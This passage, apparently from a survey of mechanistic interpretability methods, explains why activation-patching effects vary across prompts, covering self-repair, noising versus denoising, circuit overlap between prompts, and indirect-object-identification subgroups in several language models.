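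A head's effect can therefore vary across a dataset that mixes these corruptions, even if the head always does the same thing. For example, in Heimersheim and Nanda's invented circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there raises the logit of "Prize" when it receives both words. If the corrupted prompt replaces only "Nobel", restoring the head's output supplies the only missing input, and the effect is 1. If the corrupted prompt replaces both words, the neuron still lacks "Peace", and the effect is 0.

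The same problem arises when researchers remove components to test a circuit. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's faithfulness rose steadily with the number of prompts in the average that replaced the removed heads. It was lower when they used values from another prompt instead of an average. They also studied a tiny transformer compiled from a program that reports the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Replacing that edge's value with zero breaks the model, but replacing it with the value from another input changes nothing, so whether the edge counts as part of the circuit depends on the choice of replacement.

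Even if every corrupted prompt follows the same recipe, the random names in it can change the effect. In the 1,000 IOI pairs of Vaidvanathan and colleagues, each clean prompt had only one partner, so the data can't separate the influence of the partner from that of the clean prompt. To separate them, the researcher can patch each clean prompt against several partners made by the same recipe. This gives two variances:

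- W, the variance of the effect across the partners of one clean prompt, averaged over clean prompts
- B, the variance across clean prompts of each prompt's mean effect

With k partners per prompt, the true variance between clean prompts is approximately B − W / k, because the prompts' means would vary by about W / k even if the clean prompts were all alike. Suppose 200 clean prompts with 10 partners each give W = 0.090 and B = 0.049. The variance between clean prompts is then 0.049 − 0.009 = 0.040, which is 31% of the combined variance of 0.130. The partners account for the other 69%. If the estimate is close to zero or negative, the data provide no evidence that the clean prompts differ.

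In this example, the experiment needs ten times as many patched runs. The researcher can limit the number of runs by testing only the heads whose effects vary most. Averaging each clean prompt's effect over its partners also gives less noisy values for the strip plots and histograms.

### Components that compensate

When a researcher patches one head, later components can change their behaviour and hide part of the effect. The backup name movers in the IOI circuit are the best-known example. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate from other work that this kind of compensation makes up about 70% of the lost contribution. Compensation that varies from prompt to prompt adds spread to the measured effects, whereas a constant 70% would shrink them all in the same proportion and preserve the pattern across prompts.

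Backup heads provide only part of the compensation when name movers are removed. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall et al., 2023) measured how the direct contribution of every later head changed after this removal, and found that the two negative name movers accounted for 39% of the compensation. These heads normally lower the logit of a name that earlier heads have promoted, so they have less to suppress once the name movers are gone. Backup heads instead attend more to the name when the name movers are missing, which raises its logit.

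In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured compensation, which they call self-repair, on ordinary text. For each head and token, they compared the head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token with the change in that logit when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text. The direct effect is the amount the head's output adds to the logit without passing through later components. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

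Across a million tokens, Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. For some heads in Pythia-410M, self-repair looked clear on average but ranged from far less than the head's direct effect to more than all of it. When it exceeded the direct effect, the model did better without the head. They picked these heads by hand, and ordinary text varies far more than a set of IOI prompts, so the result doesn't show how much self-repair varies within one task.

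Part of self-repair comes from a step that most analyses ignore. Before the model computes logits, a normalisation step called LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, and this magnifies everything that the other components wrote. For a head whose output affects nothing else before the final step, Rushing and Nanda derive

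change in logit = (S / S′ − 1) × original logit + (S / S′) × change in direct effect

where S and S′ are the divisors before and after the patch. The same formula holds for a logit difference. Suppose that a head adds 0.5 to the logit difference on two prompts, that replacing its output removes this contribution entirely, and that S / S′ is 1.02 on both. If the full logit difference is 10 on one prompt, the measured change is 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. If it is 2 on the other, the change is 0.04 − 0.51 = −0.47. The head did exactly the same thing, but its effect looks about 50% larger on the second prompt.

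Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they present the figure as a rough guide. They calculated it only on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect, and clipped each token's percentage to between 0 and 100, because direct effects close to zero otherwise produced extreme ratios, a problem that also affects faithfulness scores.

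Individual neurons also contribute to self-repair. Some partly cancel a head's output, and they cancel less when the head is removed. The neurons involved differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that contributed most on each of the tokens with the most self-repair. No neuron was in the top ten on more than 16% of these tokens.

For a head that writes to the output, researchers can compute the direct effect from the clean run, without patching, and compare it with the patching effect. If the direct effect is steady across prompts but the patching effect varies, the spread probably arises in later components. Holding the LayerNorm divisor at its clean value during the patch shows how much of the spread comes from normalisation. Neither check is enough for heads that act mainly through other heads, such as the S-inhibition heads. For these,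 path patching can isolate the connection to a chosen target.

### Why noising and denoising disagree

Backup heads are one reason noising and denoising can give different results for the same head. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls a connection an OR gate if either of two components, A and B, is enough, an AND gate if it needs both, and an ADDER gate if their contributions add up. The table gives the share of the gap that patching A alone would remove or restore in an idealised case, with A and B contributing equally to the ADDER gate.

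| Arrangement | Noising A removes | Denoising A restores |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that name mover 9.9 has most of its effect in denoising, as expected if other heads can replace it, and that S-inhibition head 8.6 has almost all of its effect in noising, which fits an AND gate.

OR gates can also create spread between prompts. Suppose that A is active on all 100 prompts of a set, and a backup B that could replace it is active on only 40. Denoising A restores the whole gap on every prompt. Noising A breaks the answer on 60 prompts and does nothing on the other 40, so A looks like a selective head with a mean effect of 0.60. The difference between prompts is in whether B is active. A scatter plot of A's noising and denoising effects shows this, because the denoising values are all the same and only the noising values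 split into two groups. Noising A and B together breaks the answer on all 100 prompts.

Chen and colleagues find one circuit by noising and another by denoising, then use the differences between them to sort edges into types. Edges that appear only in the noising circuit belong to AND gates, edges only in the denoising circuit belong to OR gates, and edges in both belong to ADDER gates. The two searches need comparable thresholds, or some ADDER edges will end up in the wrong group. In their experiments, OR gates typically linked backup paths for the same function, and AND gates often joined paths for different functions that were both necessary. Most methods for finding circuits use noising, so they tend to miss some or all of the edges in an OR gate.

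Both searches used in this sorting look for the circuit that best matches the model on average over all prompt pairs, so each edge gets a single label for the whole dataset. In the example with A and B, an average would not show that the backup was available on 40 prompts and missing on 60. Seeing that requires the noising and denoising effects for each prompt.

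## How far prompts of one task share their components

Ranking components by their average effect loses little if every prompt of a task relies on the same components. If some prompts rely on different ones, the ranking can drop components that matter for those prompts, or merge two mechanisms into one circuit. Studies that compare circuits prompt by prompt disagree about how much the circuits overlap, probably in large part because the studies count units of different sizes.

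### Dilution

Suppose that three heads matter for a task. Head A adds 0.5 to the logit difference on 80% of prompts and nothing on the rest. Head B adds 0.5 on the other 20%, and head C adds 0.15 on every prompt. Their mean effects are 0.40, 0.10 and 0.15, so a researcher who keeps the two heads with the highest means drops B, even though B has the largest effect on a fifth of the prompts.

A head with an effect of e on a share p of the prompts and no effect on the rest has a mean effect of p × e. It outranks a head with an effect of c on every prompt only if p is larger than c / e. For heads B and C, c / e is 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.30, so B would have to act on more than 30% of the prompts to outrank C, although B's effect is over three times as large where it acts.

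Faithfulness may not reveal the loss. If the effects are additive and no other head matters, the full model's total is 0.65 on every prompt. The table gives the share of this total that each pair of heads reproduces.

| Circuit | On the 80% of prompts that use A | On the 20% that use B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 100% | 23% | 85% |
| A and B | 77% | 77% | 77% |

With the usual target of 80%, the circuit of A and C passes and the circuit of A and B fails. A circuit with all three heads would avoid the problem, but it would combine two routes without showing that they belong to different prompts.

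### One circuit for two tasks

Rai and colleagues produced this kind of combination deliberately, by mixing prompts from two tasks and searching for a single circuit. Their tasks included two-number addition and entity binding, in which the model has to remember which object goes with which container. One entity-binding prompt puts a key in box D and a rose in box C, then asks what box D contains. To find each circuit, they scored edges with EAP-IG on 600 prompts and kept the top 5%. They then measured faithfulness on 200 held-out prompts from each task. The table gives the scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta.

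| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

A score below 0 means that the circuit did worse than a model whose edges all carry corrupted values. Each single-task circuit fails on the other task, which suggests that the model handles addition and binding differently. Yet the mixed circuit matches the addition circuit on addition and beats the binding circuit on binding, so a researcher who saw only those two scores would have no reason to suspect two mechanisms.

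Rai and colleagues then found that 28% of the mixed circuit's edges were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the binding circuit, and 2% in neither. They take this as evidence that the mixed circuit joins parts of two mechanisms and isn't a new one that serves both tasks. The 2% is weak support for that. An edge's score on the mixture is the average of its scores on the two tasks, so an edge that ranks high on the mixture nearly always ranks high on at least one of them. The failure of each single-task circuit on the other task is better evidence.

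The edge shares help explain why the mixed circuit works. All three circuits have the same number of edges, so the mixed one must include about 43% of the addition circuit's edges (28% + 15%) and 83% of the binding circuit's. It leaves out more than half of the addition circuit's edges but is just as faithful on addition. The model has roughly a million edges, so the top 5% is about 50,000. That was evidently more than addition needed, which left room for a second mechanism in the same circuit.

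The pattern held for all ten combinations of model and task pair that they tested with EAP-IG, in GPT-2 small, Llama and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. No half-and-half circuit scored below 0.46 on either of its tasks. The pattern also held in GPT-2 small when they patched every edge directly, using a mixture of IOI and a task of continuing a repeated sequence of names, so EAP-IG's gradient estimate cannot be the only cause.

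They also varied the proportions of that mixture, using EAP-IG. A circuit found using only sequence prompts did worse on IOI than the corrupted baseline. Once IOI prompts made up 30% of the data, the circuit reached 88% of the faithfulness of one built for IOI alone, and at 40% it was equally faithful. So mixing in other prompts did little harm to a task that made up about a third of the data, at least with a circuit this large.

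There were exceptions when Rai and colleagues used plain EAP, the less accurate estimate. In Llama, the circuit found on half addition and half binding prompts scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on binding, where the binding circuit scored 0.49. The mixed circuit still contained 73% of the binding circuit's edges, so it presumably lacked a few that binding needs. Counting shared edges is therefore a poor way to predict whether a circuit will work. Rai and colleagues conclude that circuit discovery can merge circuits and that faithfulness scores don't reveal it, but that merging doesn't happen in every mixture. Their tests on differently worded versions of single tasks suggest that the problem also arises within one task, so they propose grouping prompts before averaging.

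### Separate circuits for a thousand prompts

Wu and colleagues, in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, compared prompts within one task by finding a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. In their main example, GPT-2 small had to make a verb agree with its subject. The prompts came from 15 sentence patterns, each with a singular and a plural version. They scored edges with their refinement of EAP-IG, which weights each gradient by how far the activation moves at that step of the interpolation between corrupted and clean inputs. They chose a circuit size at which the average unfaithfulness fell below 0.2 and computed the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits.

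The templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. A two-dimensional map of the prompts, based on the edge ranking for each prompt, showed the same two groups. Circuits also depended on the template for IOI and for predicting a later year, in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The IOI result in GPT-2 small is less certain, because even circuits of 6,000 edges, nearly a fifth of the model's total, had an average unfaithfulness above 0.2.

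A circuit from one template can favour the wrong answer on another. The two prompts mentioned earlier, whose circuits had few edges in common, were "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent". On the teachers prompt, the full model's probability margin for the intended verb form was 0.12. The prompt's own circuit gave 0.07, and the circuit from the senators prompt gave −0.22, which favours the wrong form. The reverse swap lowered the margin much less. On the senators prompt, the circuit from the teachers prompt gave 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the full model.

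The position of the noun that determines the verb may explain the two groups. In some templates this noun is the last word of the prompt, as in "The teachers the parent", and in others it comes earlier, as in the sentence about the senators. If the clean and corrupted prompts differ only in the last word, all activations at earlier positions are identical in the two runs, and no head has to move the noun's number to a later position. If the differing word comes earlier, some head must move that information to the end. This could produce two sets of edges with little overlap even if the model chose the verb in the same way once the information arrived. Sorting the templates by the position of this noun and comparing the overlaps would test the idea.

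Wu and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that if each template can activate its own circuit, a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because people can phrase the task in countless ways. That follows only if new templates keep activating new circuits. Two groups among 30 templates might also mean that a few circuits cover most phrasings, though the three tasks are too simple to settle this.

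They also used two code-completion tasks to test whether sparse models, which are trained to have very few nonzero weights, would merge the circuits for different templates. On the task of choosing the right closing quotation mark, circuits from different templates had an average Jaccard index of 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in an ordinary model with a similar test loss. Among the sparse models, the overlap grew as the number of nonzero weights fell, but so did the overlap between unrelated tasks. The greater overlap may therefore mean only that unrelated computations share the same parts of the model.

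### Evidence that prompts reuse components

Li and Subramani (2026) used a similar approach in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* and got very different results. They studied five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, on six tasks: addition, true-or-false logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of school science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every unit with EAP-IG and took the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. They did this once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the units, and once with individual MLP neurons.

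They then measured how much of each prompt's circuit recurs across the task. Let C_i be the circuit for prompt i, n the number of prompts, and S_P the set of units that appear in at least a share P of the n circuits. The measure is

Reuse@P = (1/n) × Σ |S_P ∩ C_i| / |C_i|

where the bars count the units in a set. If every circuit has ten units, of which eight appear on all prompts and two only on that prompt, Reuse@50% is 0.8. The table gives the median over models and tasks at P = 50%. RelP, or relevance patching, is a second scoring method, which replaces the ordinary gradient with a signal designed to approximate patching more closely.

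| Units | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% |

Prompts of one task share nearly all of their components but almost none of their neurons. The measured overlap also depends on P. Suppose half of the prompts use one set of ten components and the other half use ten different ones. Each component then appears in exactly 50% of the circuits, so all 20 belong to S_P and Reuse@50% is 100%, even though the two halves share nothing. With an 80/20 split, the score would be 80%. A high value at P = 50% therefore can't rule out that the prompts use two different mechanisms.

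Stricter thresholds are more informative. At P = 85%, a component can't count as shared if a group of more than 15% of the prompts never uses it. The mean for heads and blocks under EAP-IG was 60.8% at this threshold. At P = 100%, where a component must appear in the circuits of all 1,000 prompts, the mean was 38.5%, which is still a considerable shared core.

Prompts of one task can also share components but activate them to different degrees. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* compares prompts that describe a task in words with prompts that give examples of it. The two styles differ greatly in performance, but both activate certain attention heads whose outputs literally describe the task. How strongly a prompt activates these heads helps explain whether the model succeeds, and some failures come from competing task representations that weaken the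 signal. In a table of per-prompt effects, such heads would probably show a smooth spread of values with no separate groups.

### Why blocks agree and neurons don't

Much of the agreement between component-level circuits comes from MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components (208 heads and 26 MLP blocks), so a circuit with 10% of them has about 24 places. Under EAP-IG, MLP blocks filled 20 to 24 of these places on average, depending on the task. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 22, or 92%. Measured reuse in this model was 91% to 100%, close to what it would be if MLP blocks filled every place regardless of the prompt.

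For IOI, the average circuit in Gemma 2 2B contained 22.2 MLP blocks and 1.8 heads. But the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small consists entirely of attention heads. If Gemma solves the task in a similar way, these circuits leave out most of the relevant heads, and their consistency is weak evidence about whether different prompts use the same ones. Computing reuse for attention heads alone would be a fairer test.

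MLP blocks score highly partly because each one combines many neurons. A block in Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 of them, and any prompt will activate some. Two prompts that use entirely different neurons in the same block still count as sharing a component. Li and Subramani suggest that the blocks also do general work that every task depends on, such as storing knowledge and converting tokens into a useful form. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components that appeared in the circuits for all six tasks were MLP blocks.

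The components that prompts of one task share aren't specific to that task. Removing a task's own component-level circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing another task's circuit. For neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. The few neurons that recur across prompts therefore matter for their task in most cases. For IOI, though, removing the shared neurons left the model's accuracy unchanged.

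Low reuse of neurons may not mean that prompts use different mechanisms. A circuit with 10% of Gemma 2 2B's neurons contains nearly 24,000 of them. If a few hundred account for most of the effect on a prompt, the rest have small scores whose order probably changes with incidental details of the wording. Reuse would then be low even if the important neurons were always the same. Comparing circuits of several sizes helps to check this, and Li and Subramani found that neurons had much lower reuse than components at every size from 1% to 30%.

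The model can also follow the same method on two prompts but use different units because their content differs. Li and Subramani repeated the experiment in Gemma 2 2B with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the residual stream with a few active features from a large set. On IOI, accuracy stayed at 100% when they removed the 256 features shared by at least half of the prompts. Removing each prompt's own top 10% of features cut the probability of the correct name by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while those that identify the indirect object differ from prompt to prompt. But a feature that represents "Mary" is no use in a prompt about "Anna", so the features would differ even if the model followed the same steps for both.

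Which components a prompt appears to use also depends on the scoring method. EAP-IG and RelP component scores on the same prompt had an average Spearman rank correlation of only 0.36, where 1 means identical rankings. Switching the scoring method changed a circuit more than switching the task did. The two methods' component-level circuits for one task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks. For IOI in Gemma 2 2B, the shared components were 95% MLP blocks under EAP-IG and 81% attention heads under RelP. The gap between components and neurons appears with both methods, so it is more trustworthy than any list of components from one of them.

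A study that reports how much prompts share should state the unit, the circuit size and the scoring method, and give a baseline, such as the average overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks. If two prompts of the same task share no more components than a prompt about addition shares with one about science, their overlap reveals little about how the model does that task. The range of templates also matters, because a dataset with one fixed format can't reveal differences between formats. Wu and colleagues found their clearest division by comparing edges across 30 sentence templates.

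### Addition and entity binding by several routes

For some tasks, researchers have described several distinct ways in which a model gets the answer. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics, many narrow rules that neurons implement, rather than a single general procedure. For example, one neuron in layer 30 most strongly boosts the answers "5", "005" and "05". They classify it under two rules, one for results between 4 and 6 and one for results that match the digit pattern 005.

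Each sum satisfies a different set of such rules, so two addition prompts can depend on different neurons in the same MLP blocks. This would help explain why reuse for addition in Gemma 2 2B was about 4% for neurons but at least 91% for components, although the evidence for the heuristics doesn't come from that experiment. Because a prompt can satisfy several rules at once, dividing addition prompts into two or three groups might not separate the mechanisms.

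Entity binding has fewer routes, and they are easier to describe. Earlier work held that models find the bound object by its position. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, propose two further mechanisms. For the prompt about the key in box D, the three work as follows:

- The positional mechanism records that box D belongs to the first pair, then retrieves the object in the first pair.
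- The lexical mechanism looks for the pair that contains "D" and retrieves the object in it.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the key itself, which works only if "key" appears in the text.

On an ordinary prompt, all three signals give the same answer, so accuracy doesn't show which one the model uses. Patching can show this if the second prompt makes the signals give different answers. Suppose a researcher patches the signal from the prompt whose answer is "key" into "The cup is in box C, the rose is in box D, the key is in box F, the pen is in box H. Box H contains the". Without the patch, the right answer is "pen". A positional signal would change it to "cup", the object in the first pair. A lexical signal would change it to "rose", which is now in box D, and a reflexive signal would change it to "key".

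Rai and colleagues describe the three mechanisms as interacting, which suggests that more than one can contribute on the same prompt. An average patching effect would then combine differences between prompts with differences in the mixture of mechanisms within each prompt. Grouping prompts can reveal the differences between them, but separating the mechanisms within a prompt requires pairs like this one, in which each mechanism predicts a different answer.

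## Subgroups of indirect-object prompts

Researchers generate IOI prompts from templates, so they can easily record the name order, wording, names and object of every prompt. Splitting the table of per-prompt effects by these labels is the simplest way to check whether one average covers several kinds of prompt. Which labels matter depends on the model.

### Lining up the positions

A heatmap with one column per token position needs a repair before anyone averages it. Counting the first word as position 1, the two name orders put the names in these places:

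| Order | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA | Mary (indirect object) | and | John (S1) | went | John (S2) |
| BABA | John (S1) | and | Mary (indirect object) | went | John (S2) |

Suppose that patching the residual stream at the indirect object restores 0.60 of the gap, and patching it at S1 restores nothing. On a set with equal numbers of ABBA and BABA prompts, the averaged heatmap shows 0.30 in both columns 2 and 4. It would look the same if patching either name restored 0.30 on every prompt. Mixing wordings spreads the effect further. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden", the comma before the names moves them to positions 3 and 5, so averaging equal numbers of prompts with and without the comma gives 0.15 in each of columns 2 to 5.

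The repair is to index the columns by role. The script that generates the prompts can store where each role falls, and the analysis then looks up the effect at that place:

```
for each prompt i:
    pos = {"IO": ..., "S1": ..., "S1+1": ..., "S2": ..., "END": ...}
    for role in pos:
        role_effect[i, role] = effect[i, pos[role]]
```

IO is the indirect object, S1+1 is the token after S1, and END is the last token. The roles should come from the clean prompt. If the corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", Mary is the indirect object in the clean run and the subject in the corrupted run, so a script that looked up the roles separately in each run would patch the wrong token.

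Haklay, Orgad and colleagues emphasized that positional structure matters for circuit analysis in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025). *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* applies the idea to search for heads missing from the IOI circuit. It uses 25 position rules, which include the roles above, the start of the sequence, and, for words without a role, offsets counted back from the last token. With 144 heads, the rules give 3,600 combinations of head and position. The known circuit contains 26 of them, leaving 3,574 candidates.

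Indexing by role aligns tokens that have the same function in the sentence, but the tokens themselves can still differ. S1+1 is "went" in the ABBA prompt and "and" in the BABA prompt, so an effect there may vary with the order of the names for reasons that have little to do with the subject. A layer-by-head map that patches each head at all positions at once doesn't need indexing by role.

### How much of the spread follows name order

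Once the columns are aligned, the next step is to measure how much of the variation in a head's effect across prompts a label explains. For example, a hypothetical head might have a mean effect of 0.55 on ABBA prompts and 0.05 on BABA prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.10 within each group. If the groups are the same size, the head's heatmap cell shows 0.30. That is 2.5 standard deviations from either group's mean, so almost no prompt has an effect close to 0.30.

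The variance of the pooled effects is the sum of a part between the groups and a part within them. For two groups with means m₁ and m₂, where a share p of the prompts belongs to the first group, the part between them is

p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₂)²

and the part within them is the average of the two groups' own variances, weighted by size. For this head, the first part is 0.25 × 0.50² = 0.0625 and the second is 0.10² = 0.01. The total is 0.0725, so name order accounts for 0.0625 / 0.0725, or about 86% of the variance.

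That share depends on the mix of prompts. If 80% of the prompts were ABBA, the mean would rise to 0.45 and the between-group variance would fall to 0.04, or 80% of the total, although the head would behave exactly as before. It is therefore better to report the two group means along with the share.

Even labels unrelated to the effects explain some of the variance by chance, on average a share of (groups − 1) / (prompts − 1). This is about 1% for two groups of 50 prompts each. For 300 prompts split into 30 groups by two name orders and 15 wordings, it is 29 / 299, or nearly 10%. Shuffling the labels many times and recomputing the share each time shows how large a share arises by chance for a given head.

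When every wording appears equally often in both orders, the researcher can also attribute separate shares of the variance to order and wording. A third share, the interaction, covers cases where order matters in some wordings but not in others. If the wordings are unbalanced, for example because most BABA prompts begin with "Then", order and wording explain some of the same variance, so the split is not unique.

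A large share for name order may still come from how the prompts are corrupted. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" turns an ABBA prompt into a BABA prompt, so patching ABBA pairs puts ABBA activations into a BABA run, and patching BABA pairs does the reverse. Rai and colleagues replace the second mention of the subject with a third name, which leaves the opening clause unchanged and doesn't create a prompt of the other order. If the gap between 0.55 and 0.05 appears with both kinds of corruption, the swap probably doesn't cause it.

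### Name order in GPT-2 small, wording in Pythia-160M

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, used a balanced set of this kind, with two name orders and 15 wordings. They traced a separate circuit for each prompt that the model answered correctly, with a method that finds which earlier outputs cause each attention head to attend where it does. They then grouped the prompts by how much their circuits overlapped.

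In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into an ABBA group and a BABA group, with no clear subgroups by wording. In Pythia-160M, they formed a larger number of small groups based on wording. Wu and colleagues had found that IOI circuits in both models depend on the template, and the balanced set shows which part of the template matters in each model. A researcher who had checked only name order in Pythia-160M, or only wording in GPT-2 small, might have concluded that the prompts were all alike.

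Franco and colleagues compared circuits in very fine units, which makes differences easier to find. They treat an edge as carrying one or more signals, where a signal is the part of a component's output that lies along one particular direction and influences a later head's attention. Each signal on each edge counts as a separate item, so two prompts could use the same heads and connections but share no items if the connections carried different signals. GPT-2 small has 10,296 possible edges in this scheme and 64 directions for each, or 658,944 possible items.

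Franco and colleagues translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced circuits in mGPT, a multilingual model. The prompts again grouped in layers, first by template structure and then by language. The heads were largely the same across languages, but some of the signals between them were specific to one language. Differences between circuits correlated with differences between the languages in syntax (0.83) and ancestry (0.88). These correlations rest on only six pairs drawn from four languages, and the researchers call them suggestive.

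### One head, different inputs

Many of the signals in GPT-2 small are the same for both name orders. The clearest exception is the input to name mover head 9.9. For each name order, Franco and colleagues chose the most typical circuit, measured by average distance to the others in its group, and compared the signals entering each head. The signals reaching 9.9 at the last token had a negative cosine similarity, so they pointed in partly opposite directions.

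In the typical BABA prompt, "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the indirect object is the second name. Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". S-inhibition head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the last token, "to". Because the signals match, head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" and copies the name to the output.

The typical ABBA prompt was "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to". Justin comes first, so a marker for the second item can't identify him. The signals that lead head 9.9 to his name have vaguer descriptions, such as tokens that complete a sequence or that mirror an earlier element in a parallel structure.

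The descriptions are the weakest part of this evidence. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, wrote them after reading passages in which each signal was strong. For the signal from 8.6 to 9.9, many of these passages are computer code or mathematical notation in which "2" follows "1" or "y" follows "x". These passages fit the description "second item" well, but they are quite different from a prompt about two people going to a garden. In a larger automated check on 13,406 signals in GPT-2 small, a judging model could reliably match 63% of the descriptions to the right passages. The detailed account is also based on only one typical prompt per order.

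The opposite directions may not indicate two mechanisms either. The S-inhibition heads carry a position signal that must differ between ABBA and BABA prompts, and if its two values lay on opposite sides of zero, their cosine similarity would be negative. Inverting the signal tends to make GPT-2 small prefer the wrong name, as one would expect if the later heads use the same signal in the same way for both orders.

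A patching experiment could help decide between these readings. The researcher would record the output of head 8.6 on a BABA prompt and insert it into the input that head 9.9 uses to compute its attention on an ABBA prompt with the same names. If 9.9 shifted its attention to the second name, the two orders would use the same signal with different values. If its attention spread out or barely changed, the ABBA prompts would more likely depend on other inputs.

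A table of head effects can miss a difference between ABBA and BABA prompts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that patching the output of head 9.9 restores 0.40 of the gap in both orders. The variance between the groups is then zero, because patching a head's output inserts the result of its attention regardless of what caused it. Patching only the connection from head 8.6 to 9.9 might still restore 0.30 on BABA prompts and 0.05 on ABBA prompts. Equal head effects show that a head matters equally in two subgroups, but not whether it gets its information in the same way. For heads with large effects, it is worth splitting the effects of their incoming connections by subgroup too.

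### Larger models and other kinds of sentence

Rai and colleagues compared a wider range of IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table lists their versions of the task and GPT-2 small's accuracy on 500 prompts of each.

| Version | What changes | GPT-2 small accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ABBA | Indirect object first | 98.8% |
| BABA | Subject first | 99.6% |
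| Letters | "Person X" and "Person Y" replace the names | 99.8% |
| Passive | The second clause ends "John was given drink by" | 94.8% |
| Filler | Adds "Mary was talking on the phone" before the last sentence | 68.4% |
| Three people | Two of the three give something to the third | 60.8% |

They grouped the prompts by their edge scores, without using the labels, into as many groups as there were prompt versions in the comparison. With ABBA, BABA and passive prompts, the groups in GPT-2 small roughly followed name order, which agrees with Franco and colleagues, and the passive prompts were spread across all three groups. In Qwen and Llama, the ABBA and BABA prompts shared a group, and most of the passive prompts were in other groups.

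Prompts with three people formed their own group in all three models, and prompts with letters separated completely from prompts with names. Filler prompts separated from ordinary prompts in Llama, mostly separated in GPT-2 small, and were in the same group as ordinary prompts in Qwen. Changes to the sentence or the names in it matter in most cases, but the label that best divides the prompts in GPT-2 small hardly matters in the two larger models.

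Some of these versions change the task as well as its form. John gives something to Mary in the active prompt, but Mary gives it to John in the passive one, so the answer, Mary, is no longer an indirect object, although it is still the name that doesn't repeat. The filler sentence mentions Mary a second time, so both names appear twice and ruling out the repeated name no longer gives an answer. GPT-2 small's accuracy drops to 68.4%, as expected if it relies heavily on repetition. Qwen and Llama still get 99.8% and 100% of these prompts right, so they must use something else as well, perhaps which person acts in the last sentence.

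Rai and colleagues also found a circuit for each name order and tested each circuit on both orders. The table gives faithfulness for circuits with the top 5% of edges.

| Model and scoring method | ABBA circuit on ABBA | ABBA circuit on BABA | BABA circuit on ABBA | BABA circuit on BABA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, EAP-IG | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| GPT-2 small, patching each edge | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
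| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, EAP-IG | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, EAP-IG | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

In GPT-2 small, the BABA circuit does about as well on ABBA prompts as the ABBA circuit does, but the ABBA circuit falls well short on BABA prompts with both scoring methods. If the two mechanisms were completely separate, both circuits would fail on the other order, so this result suggests that the BABA circuit contains most of what ABBA prompts need, plus something more. The extra part could be the "second item" signal, though nobody has tested that directly. The BABA circuit, with about 1,600 edges, is also large enough to include edges that matter only slightly on BABA prompts but a great deal on ABBA prompts.

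The loss is smaller in the larger models. On BABA prompts, Qwen's ABBA circuit scores 0.86 and its BABA circuit scores 0.90. Llama's ABBA circuit scores 0.14 lower than its BABA circuit on BABA prompts, but no lower than it does on ABBA prompts. By contrast, the circuits for names and for letters fail on each other's prompts in all three models. In Qwen, for example, the letters circuit scores 0.66 on prompts with names, while the names circuit scores 0.93.

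The studies differ in more than model size, so they don't establish that larger models handle name order more uniformly. Rai and colleagues grouped prompts by edges, while Franco and colleagues used the signals on those edges, so a division between prompts could appear in the signals but not in the edges. Tracing the signals in Qwen and Llama would show whether ABBA and BABA prompts also have similar signals in those models.

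### Why two studies disagree about the error rate
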